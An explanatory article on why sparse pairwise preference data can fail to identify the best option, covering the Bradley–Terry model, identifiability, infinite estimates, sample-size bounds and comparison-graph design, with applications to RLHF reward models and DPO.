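# Why pairwise preference data with few comparisons per option can fail to identify the best option

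## How comparisons are turned into a choice of the best option

Pairwise preference data records judgements about which of two options is better. Chess results and many wine tastings have this form. Much of the feedback that developers collect to train language models does too, with a person or an AI judge reading two responses to the same prompt and picking one. A statistical model then turns the judgements into a score for each option, and the option with the highest score counts as the best. This procedure can fail when some options were compared only a few times, or when the compared pairs were badly spread.

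Suppose a language model has written three responses, A, B and C, to a request to explain the tides. Judges compare A with B four times and prefer A three times. They compare B with C five times and prefer C three times. Nobody compares A with C. A beat B at odds of 3 to 1 and C beat B at odds of 3 to 2, so by the usual calculation A should beat C at odds of 2 to 1, and A is chosen as the best response.

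### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from "both beat B" to "A beats C at 2 to 1" takes an assumption about how preferences fit together. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a single score sᵢ and sets

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The odds that i beats j are then exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 3 that B beats C, then they are 2 to 1 that A beats C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this multiplication rule alone is enough to derive the model. They trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

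Score gaps mean little until one converts them into preferences:

| Score gap | Odds for the higher option | Share of judgements, higher : lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 : 50 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55 : 45 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62 : 38 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73 : 27 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88 : 12 |

When the gap between two scores is small, the higher-scoring option's chance of winning exceeds 50% by about a quarter of the gap, so a gap of 0.2 means a chance of about 55%.

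The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scores' overall level. Analysts set that level by convention, either by fixing one option's score at zero or by making the scores sum to zero. A score of 1.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores from the same fit.

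To find the scores, analysts usually take the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of scores under which the observed results are most probable. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j. If the judgements are independent, the logarithm of their probability is

log-likelihood = Σ [ wᵢⱼ log P(i preferred to j) + wⱼᵢ log P(j preferred to i) ],

with the sum running over all pairs. In the example the best fit reproduces both observed fractions exactly. With B at zero, A gets log 3, or 1.10, and C gets log 1.5, or 0.41. Under these scores the nine results, in the order in which they arrived, have a probability of 0.0036. Three equal scores would give them 0.0020. So the data favour the fitted scores over "no difference at all" by a factor of less than two, which is thin support for a declared winner.

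Suppose the judges also compare A with C three times and prefer C twice. This direct evidence favors C by 2 to 1, but the indirect evidence through B favors A by 2 to 1. No set of scores can match all three observed fractions, so the estimate is a compromise that puts B at 0, A at 0.62 and C at 0.75. C now ranks first, and its lead over A corresponds to a predicted preference of about 53:47.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the maximum, the number of wins the model expects for each option equals the number it actually had. A, for instance, won four of its seven comparisons, and the fitted scores give it 4 × 0.65 wins against B plus 3 × 0.47 against C, which is 4.0. For a fixed set of comparisons, the scores therefore depend only on the win totals. The model treats circular preferences as noise, so if three judges who said "A over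 B, B over C, C over A" had all said the reverse, every total and every score would be the same.

### The comparison graph

The comparison graph records which pairs the judges saw and how often, but not who won. Each option is a point, and each link between two points carries the number of times judges compared those options. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, write this count as mᵢⱼ for options i and j, with zero meaning no link. After nine judgements, the graph of the example was a chain, with 4 on the link between A and B and 5 on the link between B and C. The last three judgements compared A with C, which turned the chain into a triangle. Adding the counts on an option's links gives its total number of comparisons, which is seven for A, nine for B and eight for C.

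Judges can compare every pair when there are few options, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, from three pairs for three options to 4,950 for a hundred. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, has few options because they are the models themselves. Fang and colleagues list 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, an average of nearly a hundred for each possible pair. The data used to train a language model has far fewer comparisons per option, because its options are single responses and most of them appear in only one comparison.

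Fang and colleagues also point out that treating the results as independent given the graph, as analysts commonly do, assumes that the choice of pairs did not depend on the scores. This assumption is easy to miss, and real data can violate it. For example, when a chess organiser matches strong players against each other, the graph depends on the scores.

### Two steps: estimating scores and picking the maximum

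To choose the best option, the analyst first estimates every option's score and then picks the option with the highest estimate. Good estimates do not guarantee a good choice, because the two steps have different standards of success.

Suppose the best of 100 options has a true score of 1 and a mediocre one has a true score of 0. If the mediocre option is estimated at 1.5 and the other 99 estimates are exactly right, the root-mean-square error is 0.15, which most people would call accurate. The procedure still chooses the mediocre option, although judges would prefer the best one to it 73 times in 100. Inaccurate estimates can also lead to the right choice. If three options have true scores of 4, 2 and 0 and estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0, the predicted preferences are badly off, but the best option still has the highest estimate.

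Choosing the best option therefore depends on the errors for particular options, above all the true best and any rivals that might overtake it, rather than on the average error over all options. *Spectral MLE* (2015), a paper on finding the top K options, shows that to separate the option in place K from the one in place K + 1, the gap between their scores has to exceed the combined error of the two estimates. When K is 1, these are the best and second-best options. This is best read as a condition for a guarantee, since errors that happen to point in a helpful direction can leave the right option on top anyway. Because errors on individual options matter, *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) concentrates on the largest error on any single option, whereas earlier work dealt with the overall squared error.

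### What "best" means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest true score would also beat any other option in a majority of judgements, because a positive score gap always gives a preference probability above one half. The definition of "best" used so far, having the highest score, therefore agrees with what a reader might more naturally take the word to mean.

The highest-scoring option in the model also beats every rival because the model places a strong restriction on preferences. If judges prefer i to j and j to k, they must prefer i to k at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. Describing a hundred options without the model would take 4,950 separate probabilities, one for each pair, whereas the model needs 99 score differences, so it may be possible to rank a long list from a fraction of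 the possible comparisons. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as an example where the restriction fails, since no set of scores can make each of three options beat the next in a circle. Where real preferences depart from the model, the highest-scoring option may not be the one that beats every rival, or no such option may exist.

### How preferences train language models

Developers of language models apply the same approach to a much larger set of options, namely every response a model might give to every prompt. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

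A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers usually make it from a language model by adding a small final layer with a single output. They train it on pairs in which a judge chose one response and rejected the other, and for each pair they minimise

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the two scores. This is the log-likelihood from above with its sign reversed. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. What changes is where the scores come from. In the example of the tides, A, B and C each had a score of their own, which the fit could move freely. A reward model computes all scores with one shared set of parameters, so that a judgement about one response alters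 the scores of others, and the network will return a score for a response that no judge has ever read.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judges compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores of each prompt's responses doesn't change any predicted preference. Scores based only on such data therefore can't be compared across prompts.

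In the reinforcement learning step the language model, called the policy in this setting, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Developers do not let it shift freely. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy, the model as it stood before this training. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

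average score − β × (distance from the reference policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form: multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

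Suppose the reference policy produces the three responses about the tides, A, B and C, equally often, and their scores come from the twelve judgements. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces C 43% of the time, A 37% and B 20%. With β at 0.1, it produces C 79% of the time, A 21% and B less than 0.1%. Reinforcement learning thus favours responses with higher estimated scores, and as β falls and the penalty weakens, the policy comes closer to always producing the response with the highest estimate.

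Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, because only the difference between their scores matters. The training loss is the one given above with these scaled log-ratios in place of the scores, and developers can minimise it directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. Estimation and choice happen in a single round of training, and the scores exist only implicitly, in how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

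Best-of-N selection is the simplest of these methods. The language model produces N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this is a way of sampling and does not change the language model. It also lacks the gradual weighting that β provides. If the three samples are A, B and C, with the scores from the twelve judgements, best-of-N returns C every time because of a 0.13 gap in scores.

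## When the comparisons do not settle which option is best

Judges may never have compared the leading options, either directly or through a chain of other options. The leading options may be connected, but by results so one-sided that some estimated scores grow without limit. Or every score may be finite but too uncertain to separate the leader from its rivals. A fitting program can print a ranking in all three cases. The analyst needs to know which case applies because repeating the same comparisons will eventually fix one-sided results and imprecision, but it won't connect options that those comparisons leave unconnected.

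### A disconnected comparison graph

Suppose judges compare response A with response B a thousand times and prefer A 700 times. They also compare C with D a thousand times and prefer C 900 times. Nobody compares a response from one pair with a response from the other. The maximum likelihood estimate puts A ahead of B by log(7/3), or 0.85, and C ahead of D by log 9, or 2.20. Both gaps are estimated precisely, but they don't determine whether A is better than C. If the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.85, 0, 2.20 and 0, then C is best. Subtracting 2 from the scores of C and D gives 0.85, 0, 0.20 and −2, and now A is best. Both sets of scores fit the data equally well because the gap within each pair is the same, so more judgements on the same pairs would not show whether A or C is best.

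C may not be better than A, even though C won 90% of its comparisons and A won only 70%. C's wins were against D, which may be a very bad response.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if repeating the comparisons in the design without limit would determine it, given the model's assumptions. A's lead over B is identified here, but A's lead over C is not. Fang and colleagues call the whole set of scores identified if, once a convention has fixed their overall level, no two different sets imply the same probabilities for the results on the graph. This is true if and only if the comparison graph is connected, because otherwise the analyst can shift one group of scores freely, as above. Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of options, the estimates converge on the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every link keeps growing. The analyst can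 therefore test for identification before any judge has answered, by checking whether a path of links joins every option to every other.

When judges have compared A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the preference between A and C is identified only under the Bradley–Terry assumption, or a similar one, that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. An analyst who doubts that assumption, and has no similar one to replace it, needs judges to compare A with C.

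Even if the graph is disconnected, unlimited data would identify the best option within each connected part, and the overall winner must be one of these. In the example, this leaves A and C as candidates and rules out B and D.

Choosing pairs at random can leave some options out of every comparison. Ninety-nine well-chosen pairs can connect a hundred options. If each of the 4,950 possible pairs instead has a 2.3% chance of selection, which gives about 114 pairs, about ten options on average appear in no pair at all. Doubling that chance gives about 228 pairs and still leaves out about one option on average. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) cites the general result that when the chance of selecting a pair is below log n/(2n), where n is the number of options, the expected number of options left out is at least √n.

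### One-sided results

Maximum likelihood estimates can be infinite even when the comparison graph is connected. Suppose option D is compared only with B, whose score is fixed at 0, and wins all three comparisons. If D's score is s, the probability of three wins is [1/(1 + exp(−s))]³. This is 0.39 when s is 1, 0.86 when s is 3 and 0.98 when s is 5. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as s increases, so no finite score maximizes it and D's estimate is infinite. An option that loses every comparison has an estimate of minus infinity for the same reason.

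In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite, unique estimates. However the options are split into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why. If one group has won every comparison with the other, adding the same amount to all of the winning group's scores makes the observed results between the groups more probable without changing predictions within either group. The analyst can always improve the fit this way, so it has no maximum.

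An unbeaten option breaks Ford's condition because no chain of wins can lead to it. The condition can also fail when every option has both won and lost. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives an example with four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only game between the two pairs. The model then rates a and b infinitely above c and d, so the fitted probability that b would beat d is 1, although the two never met.

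When Ford's condition fails, a single comparison can put an option in first place. In the twelve judgements about the tides, the condition held and C led with a score of 0.75. Suppose we add a fourth response, D, and one judge prefers it to B, the weakest of the three. D's score is then infinite, so D ranks first. If D were exactly as good as B, this would happen half the time. Now suppose a fifth response, E, beats B in 20 comparisons out of 20. E's score is also infinite, so maximum likelihood cannot order D and E, although most people would bet on E. Butler and Whelan call the fitted probability that one such option beats the other arbitrary, because every value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

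Software can hide the problem. Fitting programs usually improve the scores step by step until the changes become small or they reach a step limit. According to Butler and Whelan, a program that reaches its limit has usually done so because some estimates do not exist. The score it prints for an unbeaten option then depends on when it stopped.

Butler and Whelan also fitted the model to the 1998 football season of the Western Athletic Conference, a 16-team American college league. Before 18 October most teams had played only three games, and Wyoming and San Diego State had both won all three of theirs. To rank teams with infinite scores, Butler and Whelan averaged each team's fitted chances of beating the other 15, counting arbitrary chances as one half. Wyoming's average was 0.967. San Diego State's was only 0.600 because it had beaten only teams that lost all their games, which left its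 chances against the other twelve arbitrary. By the end of the season San Diego State had won seven games and lost one, Wyoming had won six and lost two, and their order had reversed. Air Force, which had already lost a game by October, finished above both.

Whereas connection depends only on the design, Ford's condition depends on the results, so analysts can check it only afterwards, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. That paper derives conditions on the scores and the graph under which the results will satisfy it with high probability. For one option the risk is easy to calculate. If it wins each comparison with probability p, it wins all or loses all of k comparisons with probability

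pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Comparisons of the option | Wins 55% | Wins 73% | Wins 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 41% | 68% |
| 5 | 7% | 21% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 28% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 8% |

After one comparison each, every option is either unbeaten or winless. With more comparisons, perfect records become rare among evenly matched options but remain common among strong ones, so the best option is especially likely to lack a finite estimate of its strength. Weaker options can also win every comparison by luck. Among a hundred equally good options with five comparisons each, about three on average will win all five.

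The best option is still identifiable under the Bradley–Terry model. Every option has some chance of losing each comparison, so enough repetition will end any winning streak. An unbeaten record is also evidence of quality, but maximum likelihood wrongly treats one win as just as conclusive as twenty.

### Finite scores that are too imprecise

Even when every score is finite, the leader may owe its position to random error. The simplest case is one pair of options that judges compare m times, with the better option winning each comparison with probability p. The analyst chooses whichever option wins more often. The better option's share of wins has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/m), and the choice is correct when this share exceeds one half. If the share is roughly normally distributed, that happens 95% of the time when p lies 1.645 standard deviations above one half. Solving for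 m gives

m = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

The result is about 10 comparisons for a preference of 73:27 (an exact calculation gives 11), about 270 for 55:45, and about 6,800 for 51:49.

When the score gap is small, the formula reduces to roughly 10.8/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. In the tides example, C led A by 0.13. If that were the true gap, judges would need to compare C directly with A about 640 times to get the order right with 95% probability. They made three such comparisons, and the nine judgements involving B added some indirect evidence.

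The 95% is the success rate for a given true preference, which the analyst does not know. If 270 comparisons come out at 52:48, the analyst can't claim to be 95% sure of the winner just because 270 would have been enough if the true preference were 55:45.

Very close contests take many comparisons to settle, but choosing the wrong option in one does little harm. If people prefer one response to another 51 times in 100, they would still prefer the wrong choice 49 times in 100. An analyst who would accept any option scoring within 0.2 of the best can plan, roughly, to detect a gap of 0.2 and ignore smaller differences. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends partly on how much loss is tolerable, which is a matter of judgement and can't be determined from the data.

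### Finding the best among many options

Now suppose the best option has 15 rivals, and judges prefer it to each of them 55% of the time. Suppose also that the analyst already suspects which option is best and has judges compare it with each rival. With 270 comparisons per rival, the best option has a 95% chance of winning a majority against any one rival, but only a 46% chance of doing so against all 15.

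To bring the total risk of error down to 5%, the analyst can use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. Each rival's contest is then allowed a fifteenth of the 5%, or a 0.33% risk of error. This raises the 1.645 in the formula to 2.71, so each rival needs about 730 comparisons, and all 15 together need about 11,000. An exact calculation, using the fact that the 15 contests are independent, gives only a slightly lower figure of about 725 comparisons per rival.

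The analyst usually does not know which option to compare with all the others. Judges could instead compare all 120 pairs about 92 times each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the same protection for about the same total number of comparisons, because results against other options provide indirect evidence about each pair.

With 1,500 rivals in place of 15, the same calculation gives about 1,570 comparisons per rival. The number of rivals has grown a hundredfold and the requirement for each has only a little more than doubled. The probability that a normal error exceeds z standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). To share the risk among more rivals, z² has to grow only with the logarithm of their number, and the number of comparisons is proportional to z². In general,

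comparisons per option ≈ constant × log n / gap²,

and the total for n options is of order n log n/gap².

*Spectral MLE* proves this law for finding the top K options when the pairs are chosen at random before any results arrive. Its method succeeds with high probability once the number of comparisons exceeds a constant times this amount. Below a smaller constant times this amount, every method has a substantial chance of failing for some set of scores with the given gap. In these theorems, the gap is a difference in exp(score) divided by the largest exp(score). For the best and second-best options, it equals 1 − exp(−score gap), which is close to the score gap when that gap is small. The theorems assume that the scores span a bounded range and that the random graph is dense enough to be connected.

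A better statistical method cannot reduce the number of comparisons below a lower bound that holds for every method. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* shows that two standard ways of estimating the scores need only a constant multiple of the minimum number. In *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Jang, Kim and Suh (2016) derive upper and lower bounds on the sample size when the pairs are fixed in advance. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor for randomly chosen pairs under somewhat restricted conditions. These bounds do not apply when an analyst chooses each new pair based on earlier results, which can sometimes greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed.

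The lower bounds also describe the worst case, in which many options are almost as good as the best one. If only one option is close to the best and the rest are far behind, the number of comparisons needed is closer to the number needed for a single pair.

The same law holds without the Bradley–Terry model. Shah and Wainwright define an option's quality as its probability of beating an option drawn at random from the whole set. Their method picks the options with the most wins, which is reasonable in their design because every pair is equally likely to be compared. The number of comparisons needed again scales as log n/gap², where the gap is now a difference between average win probabilities. Their lower bound holds even when preferences are known to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so in this design assuming the model can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a constant factor.

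Shah and Wainwright's theorem shows how the number of comparisons needed grows, but it is of little use for deciding how many to collect, because its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 3,100 at any n. In the example with 16 options, where the best option's average win probability is 0.05 above that of its rivals, the theorem guarantees success at about 71,000 comparisons per option, though with an error probability far below 5%. It rules out reliable success only below about 23 comparisons per option. Comparing every pair 92 times uses 1,380 per option, which lies between these figures.

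Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, come closer to a usable number. They find the exact constant for maximum likelihood in the limit of very many options. To find the single best option when all scores are close together, the threshold is

8 log(n − 1) / gap² comparisons per option.

For 16 options and a score gap of 0.2, the threshold is about 540 comparisons per option. Under a normal approximation, comparing each option 540 times would identify the best one only about 72% of the time. The threshold marks where success becomes reliable as the number of options grows without limit, and it is too low for a short list. The proof that no method can do better also requires each pair to be compared at least on the order of (log n)⁸ times, where n is the number of options. Taken literally, that expression gives about 200,000 comparisons per pair for 100 options.

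The formula also depends on the range of the scores. Comparing two close options is more informative than comparing a pair with an 88:12 favourite, where the result is already fairly predictable. If p is the probability that one option beats the other, a comparison gives p(1 − p) units of information about their score gap, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.11 at 88:12. If nearly all options score 2 below the best, which makes the best an 88:12 favourite against each of them, the constant rises from 8 to about 19.

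Chen and colleagues also find that picking a single winner is harder than picking a broad group. Recovering most of the top quarter of a long list requires the number of comparisons per option, multiplied by the squared gap, to become large, but not to grow as fast as log n. Recovering most of the top five does require this product to grow as fast as log n. Limited data may therefore be enough to justify a shortlist but not a single winner.

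The Chatbot Arena data that Fang and colleagues list average about 5,100 comparisons per language model. If these comparisons were spread evenly and the models had similar scores, then by the union bound an analyst could identify, with 95% probability, a leader that people prefer to every other model by about 53:47.

### What a prior or penalty can supply

An obvious reply is that nobody has to use plain maximum likelihood. Analysts often subtract a penalty for large scores and maximise

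log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (sum of squared scores),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to assuming before seeing any data that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√λ, and then choosing the most probable scores. Such an assumption is called a prior. Fang and colleagues recommend neither version over the other, but they note that either can deal with the missing estimates, and that a penalty of this kind gives a unique, finite solution whatever the results.

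The penalty partly fixes this problem. With λ at 1, an option that wins its only comparison gets a lead of 0.67 over its opponent, and one that wins 20 out of 20 gets a lead of 2.65. Plain maximum likelihood would make both leads infinite. The penalty has little effect when there are many mixed results. If A wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons with B, the penalty reduces A's lead only from 0.847 to 0.845.

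A single comparison shows which option won, but the estimated size of its lead depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of λ. From one win, the model estimates a preference of 66:34 at λ = 1, 89:11 at λ = 0.1, and 98:2 at λ = 0.01.

The choice can also affect the ranking. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) examines a related remedy that adds a small fraction of a win to each side of every possible pair, including pairs that nobody compared. In its example with four options, option 1 beats option 2 twice and loses once, option 4 beats option 3 twice and loses once, and option 1 beats option 4 in the only comparison between the two pairs. Adding 0.1 of a win ranks option 2 second and option 4 third, while adding 0.5 reverses them. Option 1 stays first in both cases, but nobody compared options 2 and 4, and their order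 depends on the fractional wins that the analyst added.

Yan's version adds the fraction only to pairs that judges compared. In the same example, the ranking stays the same for additions from 0.001 to 2, but the estimated odds that option 1 beats option 4 still range from about 1,000 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1. The method gives a unique answer only if the comparison graph is connected, so it can handle one-sided results but not groups of options that were never compared with each other.

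The penalty on squared scores produces a ranking even when the graph is disconnected. In the example with A against B and C against D, suppose judges repeat both comparisons without limit and the win rates stay at 70% and 90%. The penalty then centres each pair on zero, which gives A a score of 0.42 and C a score of 1.10, so C wins. This result depends on the assumption that the two pairs are equally good on average. If the analyst believed that C and D came from a weaker language model and set the prior mean for both of them 1 lower, C's score would fall to 0.10 and A would win. Either belief might be reasonable, and there may be good outside evidence for one of them, but these comparisons provide no evidence for choosing between them.

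An analyst who keeps the whole range of scores that the prior and the data allow, not just the most probable set, will at least see the uncertainty. With the original prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that C is better than A is 75%, and it would stay there however many more times judges compared A with B and C with D.

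## How the pattern of comparisons affects the error in the scores

The sample sizes above assumed that judges compare the two options of interest directly, or spread their comparisons evenly over all pairs. Real data seldom fit either assumption. Fang and colleagues note that real networks tend to form clusters, and that some options have far more links than others. For the same number of judgements, the choice of pairs can triple the random error in the difference between two scores.

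### Comparisons as wires

If judges compare only two options, A and B, m times, and A wins each comparison with probability p, the estimated difference between the two options' scores has a variance of about 1/(m p(1 − p)). This is about 4/m when the options are close in quality.

In the tides example, the first nine judgements compared A with B four times and B with C five times. A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The errors in those two leads are independent, so their variances add, giving 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.8. The three later judgements compared A with C directly, which gives a separate estimate with a variance of 4/3. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the reciprocal of its variance. The reciprocal of the combined variance is then the sum of the two reciprocals, 1/1.8 + 3/4 = 1.31, so the combined variance is 0.77 and the standard error,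 its square root, is 0.88. C's lead of 0.13 is about a seventh of the standard error.

Electrical resistors follow the same two rules. Resistances add when current has to pass through one resistor after another, and their reciprocals, called conductances, add when the resistors lie side by side. So one can treat every comparison as a wire with a resistance of 1. Five comparisons of B with C are five wires side by side, with a joint resistance of 1/5. The effective resistance between two options is what a meter would read if someone connected it to those two points of the network, and

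variance of the estimated score difference ≈ 4 × effective resistance.

The factor of 4 comes from assuming that all the options are close in quality. Without that assumption, each wire has a conductance of p(1 − p) instead of 1, and the variance equals the effective resistance without the factor of 4. With the fitted scores for A, B and C, this correction raises the standard error only from 0.88 to 0.90.

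Most comparison graphs do not break down into wires in a row and wires side by side, and for those one needs the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is an option's total number of comparisons, and each other entry is minus the number of comparisons between two options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −4 | −3 |
| B | −4 | 9 | −5 |
| C | −3 | −5 | 8 |

Multiplying this matrix by a list of voltages gives the current that must enter or leave at each point. As Han and colleagues set out, one sends a unit of current in at A, takes it out at C, and solves for the voltages. With C at zero, A is at 9/47 and B at 4/47. The voltage difference between A and C is the effective resistance, 0.19, and four times that is again 0.77. For any two options i and j the general formula is

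Rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ),

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Laplacian and eᵢ is a column of zeros with a 1 in place i.

When one unit of current flows from A to C, 0.57 goes through the direct wires and 0.43 goes through B. These are roughly the weights that the fit gives to direct and indirect evidence. The direct comparisons put C ahead by 0.69 and the indirect ones put A ahead by 0.69, so the weighted average puts C ahead by 0.10, close to the 0.13 of the exact fit.

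### Ninety comparisons among ten options

Suppose judges can make 90 comparisons among ten options of similar quality. They could arrange the options in a chain and compare each of the nine neighbouring pairs ten times. They could form a star by choosing one option as the hub and comparing it ten times with each of the other nine. Or they could compare all 45 pairs twice.

In the chain, the two end options are nine links apart and each link has a resistance of 1/10, so the resistance between them is 0.9 and the standard error is √(4 × 0.9), or 1.9. In the star, any two outer options are two links apart, so the resistance is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.89. When judges compare all pairs twice, every pair is connected by one direct route, eight routes through a third option, and longer routes. The resistance is then 2/(10 × 2), or 0.1, for every pair.

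| Design | Standard error for a compared pair | Standard error for the worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| Star | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| All pairs twice | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the worst pair in each design had a true score gap of 1, the estimates would put those two options in the right order about 70% of the time in the chain, 87% in the star and 94% with all pairs. The chain would need 810 comparisons to reach about 94% for its two end options.

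The figures in the column are identical because multiplying each link's effective resistance by its number of comparisons and adding up the results always gives the number of options minus one. The average over all 90 comparisons is therefore 9/90, or 0.1, in any connected design. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a related result: the best achievable error, averaged over the pairs that judges compare, depends on the numbers of options and comparisons but, up to a constant factor, not on the pattern. An analyst who tests the fitted scores on fresh comparisons of the same pairs would thus find the chain about as good as the other designs. The chain is weaker on the pairs that nobody compared, which may well include the best option and its closest rival.

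The total squared error over all options depends on the pattern of comparisons. With n options and N comparisons, Shah and colleagues find that this error is of order n²/N at best. All pairs and the star both achieve this, and so do expanders, which are graphs where every option has only a few links but no large group is nearly cut off. For a chain, a ring, or two dense groups joined by one link, the error is at least of order n³/N and at most of order n⁴/N. They conjecture that the error is proportional to the sum of the effective resistances over all pairs, which would make it of order n³/N for the chain. In their simulations, which used six ways of choosing the true scores, the chain and the two joined groups had the largest errors, while the star and all pairs had the smallest.

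The pattern of comparisons matters more as the list grows. With 100 options and 900 comparisons, the ratio of comparisons to options is the same as before, and the star's leaf-to-leaf standard error is still about 0.9, but the chain's end-to-end standard error rises to 6.6. Judges cannot compare all 4,950 pairs with 900 comparisons, but a well-mixed selection in which each option appears 18 times gives a standard error of about 0.7 for a typical pair. This is why Shah and colleagues recommend such a selection, called a sparse expander, over comparing all pairs when the budget is small.

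Although the star is of the best order, the resistance between two of its outer options is always twice that of the all-pairs design with the same budget, so it needs twice as many comparisons for the same precision. The hub's quality also matters because lopsided comparisons give less information. If the hub wins or loses 88% of its comparisons, the standard error between two outer options rises from 0.89 to 1.38. A very weak baseline response would therefore be a poor hub for telling good responses apart.

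### Options with few comparisons

Now add an eleventh option to any of these designs and let judges compare it once, with any of the others. All current to or from the new option has to pass through one wire, so its effective resistance to every other option is at least 1 and the standard error is at least 2. A million further comparisons among the other ten would not lower this. An interval of two standard errors either side of an even match runs from a 2% chance of winning to a 98% chance, which is nearly no information. (Maximum likelihood gives such an option an infinite score, as described above, so 2 is a measure of how little the data contain and not the spread of any estimates one could observe.)

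With k comparisons the minimum is 2/√k: 1 for four comparisons, 0.5 for sixteen and 0.2 for a hundred.

In a well-connected graph the counts alone nearly determine the effective resistance. Han and colleagues prove that if judges compare each pair at most once, the resistance between options i and j, with dᵢ and dⱼ comparisons, lies between

1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ − 2mᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ) and (1 + 1/λ₂)(1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ) − 2mᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ).

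mᵢⱼ is 1 if judges compared options i and j and 0 otherwise, and λ₂ is the spectral gap, a measure of connection explained below. When λ₂ is large, both limits are close to 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, so most of the error comes from the option with fewer comparisons. If one option has 5,000 comparisons and its rival has 5, the standard error is about 0.89, and 5,000 more comparisons for the first would lower it by less than 0.001.

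The approximation fails when the graph is poorly connected. The ends of the ten-option chain have ten comparisons each, so the approximation gives a resistance of 0.2 between them, but the true resistance is 0.9. An analyst who reports only how often each option appeared would miss this error.

Men's professional tennis has a very uneven but well-connected comparison graph. Han and colleagues analyzed 124,005 matches among 1,076 players between 1980 and 2024. Players had between 21 and 1,503 matches each, but the standard errors for score differences ranged only from about 0.10 to 0.64, partly because the error falls with the square root of the number of matches. To check these figures, they treated the fitted scores as the truth and simulated new results for the same fixtures 1,000 times. For nine selected pairs of players, four of which had never met, the usual 95% interval contained the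 true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. Indirect evidence was therefore enough to give reliable intervals for pairs who had never met, though the simulated results followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real matches may not.

### The spectral gap

Effective resistance describes one pair. The spectral gap describes the weakest connection anywhere in the graph. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian (the smallest is always zero), and it equals the lowest value that

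Σ mᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ²

can take when one assigns each option i a number xᵢ, with the numbers adding to zero and not all equal to zero. The value is low when some group of options has few comparisons with the rest, because one can then give that group one number and everything else another, and almost no comparison spans the difference.

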